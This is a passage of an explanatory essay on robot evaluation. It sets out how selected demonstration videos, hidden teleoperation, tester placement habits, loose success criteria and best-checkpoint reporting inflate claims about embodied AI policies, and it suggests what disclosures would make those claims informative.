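# Separating cherry-picked demonstrations from representative performance in embodied AI evaluation

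## What does a claim about a robot's performance actually say?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts through a physical body, usually a robot with arms, wheels or legs. Evaluating it means finding out what the robot can do, how often it succeeds, and under which conditions. Researchers used to train a separate program for each robot, task and room, and people could learn most of what they wanted to know by testing the program in that room. Companies now build models for homes and factories that their developers have never seen, and they often introduce these models to the public with videos of a robot folding a shirt, loading a dishwasher or clearing a table. But a buyer or regulator needs to know how often the robot would succeed, and how safely, in the place where it will work.

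### How a robot policy works and how people test it

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on varied data so that it can control robots across many tasks, settings or bodies. Many are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google system. Its developers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work.

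The policy is the trained program that chooses the robot's actions. In simplified notation, it is a probability distribution π(A | o), where o is the current observation (camera images, the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints) and A is a short run of future movements. The robot carries out those movements, takes a new observation, and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Many policies sample from this distribution, so the same policy can succeed and then fail from starts that look identical to a person. A checkpoint is one of the many versions of a policy saved during training, and a company may install a new one on robots it has already sold.

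Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. An operator steers the robot through a task, and the recording becomes a training demonstration. The company Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of teleoperated data for its VLA π0, according to Kadam and Parsa. Robotics papers tend to call these recordings "demonstrations", which readers can confuse with public demonstrations, the videos or live showings of a robot at work that its makers select and present. A public demonstration may show the policy acting alone, a person controlling the robot, or some of each, and the footage can look much the same. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a paid cleaning service, Tau, whose humanoid robots move about customers' homes while staff steer them from an office a few miles away. Tau tells its customers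 about the remote staff, but a viewer would not learn about them from a short clip of one of its robots mopping a floor.

A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt by the policy at one task from one initial condition, which is the starting arrangement of objects, robot, cameras and lighting. The success rate is the share of trials that meet a stated success criterion, while a progress score gives partial credit for the stages of the task that the robot completed. The two can differ widely. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that picked up both spatulas and flipped a pancake in all 23 trials, but served the pancake in only 4 because it could not reliably lift it after flipping. An intervention is any human action during a trial that helps, corrects or stops the robot.

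### One dinner table, three claims

Suppose a company publishes a video of its robot clearing a dinner table. The most modest reading is that the robot has cleared a table at least once, an existence claim that one genuine autonomous trial proves. Such proof can be important. If no robot had ever lifted a wine glass by its stem, a single success would show that the arm, gripper and policy can do it. But an existence claim is compatible with almost any success rate. A policy that succeeds in one trial out of twenty will produce a successful recording after twenty attempts on average.

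A laboratory claim includes a success rate. Suppose a company runs 50 trials in its own test room and the robot succeeds in 43, or 86%. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what the robot was doing, and published versions of a task such as cleaning a table differ enormously. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a set of physical tests in everyday places, includes a trial with the instruction "Clean the table" on a canteen terrace in Singapore at 5 p.m. A plate with two paper balls is already in a tray, and the robot has 40 seconds to add a fork, a spoon, a cup and the cup's cap. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019), a university team's report on a household-robot competition, describes a harder task with the same name. After a family dinner, the robot must put plates and small spoons into a dishwasher, with extra credit for opening the machine and loading the detergent. In *The Robot Household Marathon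 Experiment* (2020), a robot set a table and then cleared it, which took about 90 minutes per run. A success rate for the canteen version would be little help in predicting success rates for the other two.

Even for the same robot and policy, the success rate depends on the test. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in two sets of physical trials. In one set, people reset the scene by hand; in the other, each trial began with the scene as the previous one had left it. DreamZero, the strongest policy, succeeded in 31.6% of the hand-reset trials and 13.1% of the others. GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 12.5% and 0.6%, respectively. Neither set gives the "true" rate, but the ranking of the policies changed much less than the rates did. A laboratory claim may therefore be a fair guide to which of two robots is better, even if it is a poor guide to how good either is.

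Households care about the deployment claim, which is that the robot will clear their table at rate p. This claim refers to a deployment distribution, meaning the tasks, objects, places and people the robot will meet in use, and how often it will meet them. A performance estimate is representative when it comes from trials drawn from that distribution or reweighted to match it, though choosing the weights is a problem of its own. At 86%, a family that eats at home every evening would find the table uncleared about once a week. The 50 trials in the test room don't show whether the rate would still be 86% in that home, with candles, leftovers and a child reaching across the table. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) accordingly treats laboratory tests and tests in public deployment as separate phases with separate results. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*,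 further distinguish success in trials from sustained operation, since a robot that works every evening also has to cope with flat batteries, lost networks and maintenance.

### What a complete claim has to fix

"Our robot clears tables 86% of the time" is too vague to be true or false. A deployment claim becomes testable once it specifies seven things, shown here for an imaginary product.

| Element | How a complete claim might settle it |
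|---|---|
| Policy version | The checkpoint on sale on 1 December, without later updates |
| Robot | The two-armed model with its standard cameras and grippers |
| Task | Move everything used at dinner to the dishwasher or the counter |
| Distribution of conditions | Weekday dinners for two to six people in customers' homes, as often as each occurs |
| Success criterion | Table empty, nothing broken, no food on the floor |
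| Time limit | 20 minutes from the instruction |
| Human help allowed | None, on site or remote; the robot may retry a failed grasp |

A performance claim depends on the policy version and the robot. A rate measured with one checkpoint may not hold for the next, and Gao and colleagues note that a motion that suits one arm may be impossible for another.

Success is harder to define than one would expect. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers present called the trial a failure, and the third called it a success. In one run of *The Robot Household Marathon Experiment*, the robot could not pick up a milk box from the floor, but the run still counted as successful because the robot's software had registered no unrecoverable failure.

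A success rate also depends on whether it counts individual items or whole tasks. A table for four might hold twenty items. If a robot handles each one correctly with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, it clears the whole table in about 67% of trials (0.98²⁰). A company could truthfully put either "98%" or "67%" on the same video.

Readers probably have to guess about human help more often than about any other element of a performance claim. Gao and colleagues point out that 90% success with retries is different from 90% on the first attempt, and they ask evaluators to state how they treat retries, aborted trials and assistance. Figures for the share of time a robot works without help need particular care. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), a Chinese news report on the American company Sunday, relays the company's results from 20 homes: 121 folding jobs, 1,860 garments,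 and no teleoperation for 99.8% of the task time. That is an impressive amount of autonomous work, but the 99.8% is not a success rate. In a 90-minute job, the remaining 0.2% is about eleven seconds, which could be enough for an operator to rescue a trial that would otherwise have failed.

Counting every intervention as a failure can also make a policy look worse than it is. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn from practice on real hardware, notes that operators step in before a mistake becomes irrecoverable, so some of the trials they interrupt would have succeeded anyway.

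### Selection, chance, and the difference between test and use

Three gaps separate a public demonstration from representative performance. One is that somebody selected which trials to show or count. Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, complains in IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) that people who watch robot videos usually do not know how many attempts came before the successful one, or under what conditions it took place. His company has proposed a standard called Solve, under which a maker would state the tasks, the test environment, and how much extra training or human help the robot needs in a new place. The item about extra training is a useful addition to the seven above, but a claim would still need a success criterion and a time limit.

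Chance is the second gap. A policy with a true success rate of 86% could easily succeed in 40 of 50 trials one week and 46 the next, and with ten trials the swings are much larger. Confidence intervals quantify this variation. Running more trials would reduce it, but each physical trial, as *X2Real* (2026) describes it, needs access to a robot and often someone to set up the scene, reset it, watch for danger and judge the outcome. Some benchmarks standardise the starting arrangement, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) observes that in several of them a person still has to produce that arrangement before every trial. For the dinner table, this means washing or replacing the plates, putting the leftovers back and sweeping up whatever broke. Repeated trials also wear out grippers and motors.

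In manual tests of short tasks, Sandhu and colleagues ran 14.8 trials an hour, with four hours of human work per 100 trials. At that rate, 1,000 trials would take about 68 hours of robot time and 40 hours of human work. The household marathon takes 90 minutes a run, so 1,000 repetitions would take 1,500 hours, and its researchers ran it five times. Sandhu and colleagues also built a system that uses AI models to invent tasks and score the results, which cuts the human work to five minutes per 100 trials. But testers lose control over the initial condition, because nobody resets the scene.

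More trials in the same room do not narrow the third gap, the difference between test and use. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists some factors that vary outside the laboratory: camera viewpoint, the wording of the instruction, the starting positions of the robot and objects, and the height of the table. Just five such factors with four settings each produce 1,024 combinations.

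This matters because learned policies often respond to irrelevant changes that people would mostly ignore. Their training may explain why. A policy is trained to reproduce the operator's movements from camera images, but the recordings don't mark which parts of an image mattered. If the plates stood in nearly the same spots in most training demonstrations, a policy that reaches for those spots fits the data about as well as one that locates the plates. Errors also compound. If the gripper misses by a centimetre, the next image shows a situation that few training demonstrations contain, so the next movement is less reliable.

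Changes in test conditions can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. Kadam and Parsa review tests on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which the policies OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90%. When testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both fell to 0%. A later model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In other tests, changing the camera viewpoint or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

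Newer systems also have this problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, added mirrors to simulated scenes in which five policies had succeeded in 61% to 73% of trials. Averaged over three mirror arrangements, the policies' success rates fell by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points, and some robots reached for the reflections of objects. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, which controlled the robot by calling software tools, had the smallest drop, but it had only 40 trials per arrangement. The worst single result was a fall from 66.7% to 4.2% when the tabletop was a mirror. Because a mirror is also an obstacle, the researchers repeated the trials for two of the policies with dull panels of the same shape. Many more trials failed only with the mirrors than only with the panels, which suggests that the reflections were a cause. A polished dining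 table reflects less than a mirror and would presumably reduce success less, but tests using only matt tabletops can't confirm this.

A robot's performance can also change because of something nobody would think to record. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from carefully matched initial conditions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team put the shirts back in the same starting positions and ran the same policy eight more times. It failed every time. At the old success rate of 65%, the chance of eight straight failures is about 1 in 4,400, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that something in the surroundings had changed, and they noticed only because they had a record of the initial conditions to compare against.

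## What can a demonstration video establish?

Kress-Gazit and colleagues could have edited genuine footage of their shirt-folding policy's successful trials into a flawless video, and viewers could not have known about the failures. The value of such a video as evidence depends on how easily its maker could have obtained it from a robot that is bad at folding shirts.

### The best of k takes

Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p each time someone films it, and that the takes are independent. It fails one take with probability 1 − p and fails all of k takes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one good take is

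1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one successful take in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it succeeds only 5% of the time, 59 attempts are enough for a 95% chance.

Suppose a viewer thinks the robot is equally likely to be good, with a 90% success rate, or poor, with a 20% success rate. If the maker films a single take, having promised to publish it whatever happens, a success is 4.5 times as likely from the good robot as from the poor one. The viewer should then be 82% confident that the robot is good. If the maker films ten takes and publishes a successful one, the ratio falls to 1.12, because either robot would probably succeed at least once. The viewer's confidence should then rise only from 50% to 53%.

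Viewers usually don't know k, and learning it can reverse the conclusion they should draw from the footage. Suppose the maker filmed until the robot succeeded, which took ten takes. The probability of nine failures followed by a success is (1 − p)⁹p, which is about 0.027 for the poor robot and one in a billion for the good one. The maker also has to disclose how many takes succeeded, because "we filmed ten takes" is compatible with anything from one success to ten. A report of "7 of 10" would be an ordinary laboratory claim, though with a small sample.

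A long uncut recording can be informative even when the maker keeps the number of takes secret. The table compares a single success with ten successes in a row.

| True success rate | One success in ten takes, at least | Ten in a row in one recording | Ten in a row in at least one of ten recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
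| 80% | Almost 1 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 90% | Almost 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

Picking the best of ten recordings multiplies the chance of showing a streak by at most ten, while each further success in the streak multiplies that chance by the robot's success rate, p. Selection therefore helps a poor robot much less when the recording shows a long streak. The maker still shouldn't choose where the recording starts and stops. If a robot with a 50% success rate makes 1,000 attempts on camera, there is a 38% chance that the footage contains ten successes in a row, and the maker could publish only that stretch. Viewers also learn little about how a robot handles other shirts from watching it fold the same shirt on the same table ten times. An uncut recording that includes failures may be the most useful, since viewers can count them.

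Cuts within a task help the maker more than retakes do. Suppose clearing a table has five stages, and the robot completes each with probability 0.5. It completes all five in about 3% of takes, so ten full takes have only a 27% chance of including a complete success. If the maker can film each stage ten times and join the successful clips, the chance of a complete video is 99.5%. The edited video would show the robot clearing a table, although it may never have done so from start to finish.

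### A prepared route: Tesla's 2016 video

So far p has been fixed, but a maker can raise it for the filmed scene alone. In 2016 Tesla released a video of nearly four minutes. *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* (Carpenter, 2023) describes the car driving through side streets, along a highway and into a parking lot. The man in the driver's seat never took the wheel. According to a caption, he was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that the car had "no human input at all".

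Six years later Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming in a deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), a Reuters report on the transcript carried by Claims Journal, the team had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took control during test runs. When the team tried to show that the car could park with nobody driving, a test car hit a fence in the company's parking lot. Elluswamy testified that the video did not show how the system performed in production cars at the time, and that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

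On this account, the video shows at most that a specially prepared car could drive itself along one route. A customer in another town had neither the prepared route nor the prepared software, yet Musk's tweet sounded like a claim about Teslas in general. To judge how reliable the car was even on its home route, viewers needed the number of test runs and the number of driver takeovers, and Tesla published neither.

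A team can prepare a household robot demonstration in the same way, by choosing plates that the gripper holds well, placing them where they were in the training demonstrations, and rehearsing until the policy works. The resulting success may be real and repeatable in that kitchen, but viewers can't tell from the video how well the policy would work with different plates.

### Who is controlling the robot?

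A viewer also needs to know whether the robot's own policy produced the success. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes between pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated control. A pre-programmed robot follows fixed instructions. It may repeat a dance almost perfectly, but one programmed to clear plates will close its gripper on empty air if someone moves them a few centimetres. If the robot is teleoperated, the success rate in the video largely reflects the operator's performance.

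Robots at a live event may still be remotely operated, even though retakes are impossible. In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a showcase near Los Angeles. Employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by The Star. The same people said the robots could walk without external control. Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software.

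One online video appears to show an Optimus bartender acknowledging human assistance. Musk didn't mention this assistance in his webcast remarks, in which he told the crowd that Optimus could babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn. Gene Munster, a technology investor, later said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event gave a "window into the potential" of such products. Both reactions make sense. The robots' arms and hands poured the drinks, so the event was evidence about the hardware, but it was very poor evidence that Optimus could do the same without an operator.

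A company's later demonstrations are hard to interpret once it has used hidden operators. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. To some viewers, this looked like an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that nobody outside the company knows what happened, and that Musk had called the movements in an earlier Optimus video "AI, not tele-operated". Tesla has used workers in headsets to train its robots, so a policy could conceivably have copied the gesture from a training demonstration.

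Two months later the humanoid IRON, made by the Chinese carmaker XPeng, fell at its first public appearance, in a Shenzhen shopping mall. Its walk was so light that people had doubted it was genuine, and TechNode (2026) reports that a company vice president said the fall had eased suspicion that a human performer was operating it. The earlier fall had made people suspect a hidden human. Neither fall is strong evidence, because robots fall both under human control and when running autonomously. A log showing which commands came from an operator would be much better evidence of who was in control.

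### NEO: a partly disclosed case

1X began selling its home robot NEO in October 2025. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), called it "the world's first consumer-ready humanoid robot" and said that it "automates everyday chores". The ten-minute launch video gave the impression that NEO could fold clothes, clean and wash dishes on its own. But according to The Jerusalem Post, the robot performed only two tasks fully autonomously: opening the door for guests and taking away a plastic cup.

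Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tested NEO around the time of its launch. Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of its tasks in that test autonomously and that an employee with a headset controlled it. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher (DroneXL, 2025). Stern writes that it also took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025).

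1X was fairly open about the operators. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that buyers would have to accept them because the company needed data from homes to improve the product. Daring Fireball still called the product a scam and doubted that it would ever become autonomous enough to be practical. "Scam" seems too harsh for an arrangement that the chief executive explained to a national newspaper in launch week. A complaint by the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, is easier to defend. He objected to the gap between what NEO could do at the time and what 1X was promising as it took customers' money. Vargas (July 2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, still found NEO's hands more impressive than its autonomy.

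Editing could have hidden the times Stern recorded. At four times normal speed, the two-minute shirt would take thirty seconds on screen. Payne, summarising an article on video ethics from the robotics site Hizook, lists this "time compression" along with equipment outside the robot that may track its position or plan its movements. The list also includes tethers, which may supply power, hold the robot up or carry data. A robot that relies on such equipment in the studio may fail in a home without it.

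### From a humanlike body to humanlike competence

Even an unedited video of a fully autonomous robot can mislead, because viewers infer abilities it doesn't show. We can safely assume that a person who can do a somersault can also pick up a drink, but a robot may do acrobatics that few humans could manage and still have great difficulty picking up a Coke can. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics".

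One reason is that acrobatics mostly involve the robot's own body and a hard, flat floor, both of which engineers can model well. Picking things up involves contact with objects that slip, bend and vary. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, made a similar point at a conference in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), he said that a robot may not accurately carry out the instructions a model generates, and that sensor readings and movements can go wrong, especially during contact with objects.

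At the same event, his company's humanoid H2-X landed badly from a side flip on stage and fell, and the lower part of one leg came off. Unitree had unveiled the robot the day before with a video in which it rolled over a car, dented a car door and leapt from a platform about four metres high. The video also included simulated emergencies, such as blocking a knife attack and pushing a pedestrian out of the way of a car. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the company intends the robot for security and emergency rescue.

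The failure on stage is compatible with the video being genuine, since a robot that lands 90% of its side flips would still fail one live attempt in ten. Footage of public failures is also selected, because people share a clip of a robot losing its leg more eagerly than one of an uneventful show. If robots have a 1% chance of falling at each event, the chance of at least one fall in 100 events is 63%, by the same formula as before. A viral clip of a fall or a success therefore proves only that the outcome is possible.

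The stronger objection to the H2-X video is that its emergencies were simulated. Pushing an actor clear of a car on cue takes much of the same strength and balance as a real rescue, but it needn't involve recognising the danger, choosing whom to push, or doing so without injuring anyone. The video included advice that users stay at least two to three metres away from the robot, which is hard to reconcile with pulling people out of danger. Fortune (2026) had warned in August that Unitree's impressive feats did not put the company on the verge of a humanoid revolution.

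### What videos are good for

Videos can still prove that a robot has done something at least once, and for some products a performance is close to the actual job. Research and education, performances and displays, and government data collection together accounted for 69% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC quoted by 凤凰网. A theme park that wants a dancing robot can learn a lot from a video of one dancing, though the park would still want to know how often the robot falls.

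Teleoperated footage also has some value because it tests the robot's body separately from its policy. If a skilled operator can load a dishwasher by controlling the robot remotely, its hands are good enough for the job and the remaining problem is mostly software. If the operator needs five minutes for a few dishes, the hardware or the remote-control system may also be a limitation. The operator's speed is only a rough guide, since a policy may eventually work faster than the people who trained it.

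Videos also preserve details that a success rate leaves out. NEO folded the shirt, so Stern's test would count as a success under a simple criterion, but her film also showed how long the robot took and how awkwardly it moved. Similarly, a scorer would record the H2-X's side flip as one failure, the same as a small stumble, but the footage shows a mechanical part detaching. Anyone deciding how close people may stand to the robot would want to see that footage. A company that publishes its failed takes shows buyers how its robot fails, which even a precise failure rate cannot do.

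### Disclosures that would make a video informative

The roboticist Charlie Kemp, then a professor at Georgia Tech and chief technology officer of the company Hello Robot, gave his students a list of "dirty secrets" to ask about. Kemp (2023), in *Lightning Talk 2*, includes the number of failures behind the video, whether it is a single take, whether its makers sped it up, how carefully they controlled the scene, and how people helped the robot. He also asks whether the video has sound, presumably because sound can give away a change of speed or a person giving instructions off camera. (Tesla set its 2016 video to the Rolling Stones.)

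Kemp declares at the start that he has a financial interest in Hello Robot, but he has shown that a company can answer many of these questions at a product launch. He labelled the videos, posted the code that controlled the robot, and released full, uncut recordings of the significant tasks.

For the robot that clears a dinner table, a useful label could fit into a few lines:

> This video was filmed in the test kitchen on 1 December, using the checkpoint on sale that day. The robot acted autonomously throughout, with no script and no remote help. This is take 4 of 12, and the robot succeeded in 7 of the 12 takes. The video runs at normal speed with no cuts. Two staff reset the table between takes. The robot had practised in this kitchen for three days. All 12 takes are online.

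The sentence about the number of takes lets the video support a limited claim about the robot's success rate in the laboratory (58%), as well as showing that the robot can do the task. From the sentence about practice, viewers can tell that the rate may be lower in a kitchen the robot has never seen. Each part of the video needs its own label for how the robot was controlled, since a robot may walk autonomously while a person moves its arms, as reportedly happened with Optimus. "Autonomous" should also mean that nobody intervened during the take.

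Viewers of a demonstration video rarely see the work that staff do. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, argues that the autonomy in headlines is "a performance" that depends on hidden workers. That is too broad as a claim about all robots, because a policy can choose every movement in a trial even if people prepared the room. But the amount of preparation matters, because a household will have to do it or pay somebody else to.

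Labels have two weaknesses. Kemp warns that people who post a video lose control of it, and a caption under the original may disappear when others copy the clip. Makers can reduce this problem by putting the control mode and playback speed in the picture. Viewers also have to trust the maker's count of takes. A company could make the count easier to check by announcing a live stream in advance, with the task, start time and number of attempts, and leaving the whole recording online.

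## How can an honest laboratory inflate its success rate?

A laboratory can report all its trials truthfully and still publish a success rate that is too high, because its researchers make many small decisions that affect the result and usually know which result they are hoping for. If a video of a robot clearing a table is labeled "take 4 of 12, 7 successes", viewers can see how many times the robot tried, but not who chose where the plates stood, what the scorer accepted as a clear table, or why the team tested this checkpoint instead of last week's.

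### Testers who find the sweet spot

Some of the clearest evidence concerns the person who sets up the scene. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, describe a fleet of ten robots that outside researchers can control over the internet. In the team's experience, the success rate measured with the same props, task and policy could go from 0% to 100%, or the other way. To find out how much of this came from the testers, they took two tasks, with a policy for each, and had three kinds of people run the trials:

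- **Experienced testers** had collected the training demonstrations. The team told them to imitate the arrangements in those recordings as closely as they could.
- **Uninformed testers** had never seen the task or the props. They read the instructions and started at once.
- **Adaptive testers** had built the policies, and tried to get the success rate as high as they could.

The adaptive testers got better results. Their placement of the objects looked random, but they chose each position based on how earlier trials had gone. When the team plotted where one of them had put a box, they saw that the tester had found and exploited a location and orientation in which the policy was likely to succeed. The team calls this the "sweet-spot effect". The uninformed testers weren't looking for such spots, but their results were less stable because each had strong placement habits and could land on a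 good or bad spot by accident. The experienced testers were fairer, though people find it hard to reproduce a distribution by hand.

A tester can record every outcome accurately and still inflate the success rate through a habit they may not have noticed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of trials when the box is on the left half of the table and 40% when it is on the right. A tester who uses both halves equally will measure about 68%. A tester who moves the box to the other side only after a failure will, in the long run, conduct 92% of trials on the left and measure 91%.

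The experiment covered only two tasks, and the adaptive testers were trying to raise the rate, so it is better evidence of what a motivated tester can do than of what testers usually do. The uninformed testers may be more worrying, because hiring honest people wouldn't solve their problem.

Yakefu and colleagues removed the tester's choice of where to place the objects. They keep some demonstrations out of training and use the first image of each as a reference. Before a trial, the tester sees a reference image laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. The team reports that results were even more stable with this method than with experienced testers, and the tester needs little knowledge of the task.

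The overlay makes trials repeatable, but the reference images come from the same recording sessions as the training data, so the measured success rate describes arrangements much like those the policy has practised. A fixed set of arrangements also lets developers tune a policy to the test, although the team has not seen this happen. *CLIFT* (2026), which improves a humanoid's policy over repeated rounds of practice, has a similar problem. It tests every round from the same fixed layouts and uses the test trials as training data for the next round, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with those layouts. *Mulligan* avoids this by testing from 50 arrangements that it never uses for collecting data.

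### The same policy at 100% and 30%

A year before RoboChallenge, Kress-Gazit and colleagues described several of these problems and recommended ways to reduce them, building on earlier guidance from fields such as human-robot interaction. They showed that a success rate depends on the scorer, since their three observers could not agree about the poured ice, and on the room, since their shirt-folding policy fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to 0 in 8. They also broke down their results by initial condition, which few robotics papers did.

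The team ran two shirt-folding policies five times each from five starting arrangements. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its trials and policy B in 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but from the other two, A succeeded in only 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. A laboratory that happened to use only the three easy arrangements would have reported 100% for policy A, and one that used only the two hard ones would have reported 30%. If a laboratory had tested A on the easy arrangements and B on the hard ones, it would have concluded that A was far better, even though A scored lower across all five.

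### What counts as a success, and what counts as a trial

Researchers often choose their own definition of success, and these definitions vary widely. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on robots with multi-fingered hands. Of these, 98 define success, each differently, and only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported rate. (Both counts are minimums, since the review may have missed some.) To count a grasp as successful, one paper requires the robot to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second, in simulation. A third measures the error when the policy signals that it has finished, so the policy influences its own score.

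A strict definition of success, chosen in advance, helps mainly with doubtful cases. *F4R* (2026) requires the object to stay in place after the robot lets go and counts ambiguous outcomes as failures. Without such a rule, the scorer has to decide after watching the trial, when it is tempting to give a promising policy the benefit of the doubt.

Laboratories face the same temptation with trials that "shouldn't count". Suppose a laboratory runs 50 trials of table clearing and gets 35 successes, 5 doubtful outcomes and 10 failures. The table shows how three defensible decisions change the success rate.

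| Decision | Successes | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a strict criterion to every trial | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| Count the doubtful outcomes as successes | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Also drop four failures blamed on a faulty gripper | 40 | 46 | 87% |
| Also restart two failed trials, and count only the second attempts, which succeed | 42 | 46 | 91% |

Some exclusions are reasonable. Yakefu and colleagues cancel an evaluation when the hardware breaks and resume it after the repair, and two of their cheaper types of arm break much more often than the others. But a policy can cause the fault by driving the arm into the table, and then dropping the trial removes a real failure. An exclusion is less likely to inflate the success rate if the reason for it can't depend on the outcome. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) removed five sets of trials before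 scoring them because the starting position of a pot lid could not be reliably reproduced. This doesn't favour any policy, though the remaining results no longer cover pots whose lids start in that position.

Retries need a similar rule. A robot that misses a cup and reaches for it again shows a useful ability, while one that succeeds after a person puts the cup back does not. Yakefu and colleagues allow the robot's own retries, but subtract half a point from the ten-point progress score for each one and stop the trial after more than four failed retries in a row. A policy can therefore complete a task and still score very low. Unrecorded interventions are more serious. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time and the operator quietly restarts every failed trial once, the measured rate rises to 91%.

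### Reporting the best checkpoint

Training produces dozens or hundreds of checkpoints, and researchers have to choose one, but the usual training measures are a poor guide. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026), a study of humanoids balancing on one leg, the training reward levelled off while success in simulated tests swung widely between neighbouring checkpoints. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four policies on a low-cost arm. With more training data, the policies predicted the operator's movements more accurately on recordings kept out of training, and they succeeded more often. But among checkpoints trained on the same recordings, the prediction error did not indicate which would succeed more often.

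Laboratories tend to test many checkpoints and keep the one that scores highest. This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but the winning score overestimates how good the policy is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 60%, and the laboratory tests each one 100 times. Their scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 69% on average. With 20 trials per checkpoint, it will be about 80%. If the laboratory tested the winner again, it would score around 60%.

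In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four training methods on nine simulated household tasks. They compared the best of about 20 checkpoints with the average of the last five, a rule they had fixed in advance. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher on average, depending on the method. When the robot had to move a plate between two racks, one method, ACT, beat another, Diffusion Policy, by 70.0% to 67.3% on best checkpoints but lost by 60.1% to 61.7% on the average of the last five.

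Part of this gap arises because some policies get worse with further training. On a dishwasher-closing task, one method's runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%, a fall far too large to be chance. A company would be right to sell an earlier checkpoint in that case. The mistake is to use the same trials both to choose the checkpoint and to report its success rate.

This practice is common enough to have become a convention. *GR00T N1* (2025), which presents a robot foundation model for humanoids, reports the highest score among the last five checkpoints in its simulated tests, following the protocol of an earlier benchmark. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) averaged the ten best of 80 to 90 rounds of testing and described the method in full "to avoid reporting cherry-picked results". Disclosure lets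 readers see the selection, but not how much it raised the score. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling cables, warns that its own figures are optimistic for this reason.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of trials and report its result on another, which is easy in simulation. The main results in *SOAR* (2026) came from the same trials used to select checkpoints, so *SOAR* also tested the final checkpoints of its method and its main rival on new trials. Its method still had the higher average in all five groups of tasks, which suggests that selection had not created its lead, though it may still have inflated the scores. A second set of trials takes much more work on physical robots, so *RACE* (2026) tries to rank checkpoints using recordings of successful behaviour and no test trials.

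### Rivals tested on different days

Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policy scored 65% before their laboratory was rearranged and 0% afterwards. Had they tested a new policy before the rearrangement and an equally good old one afterwards, and had both policies been affected in the same way, they would have reported a 65-point improvement caused entirely by the rearrangement.

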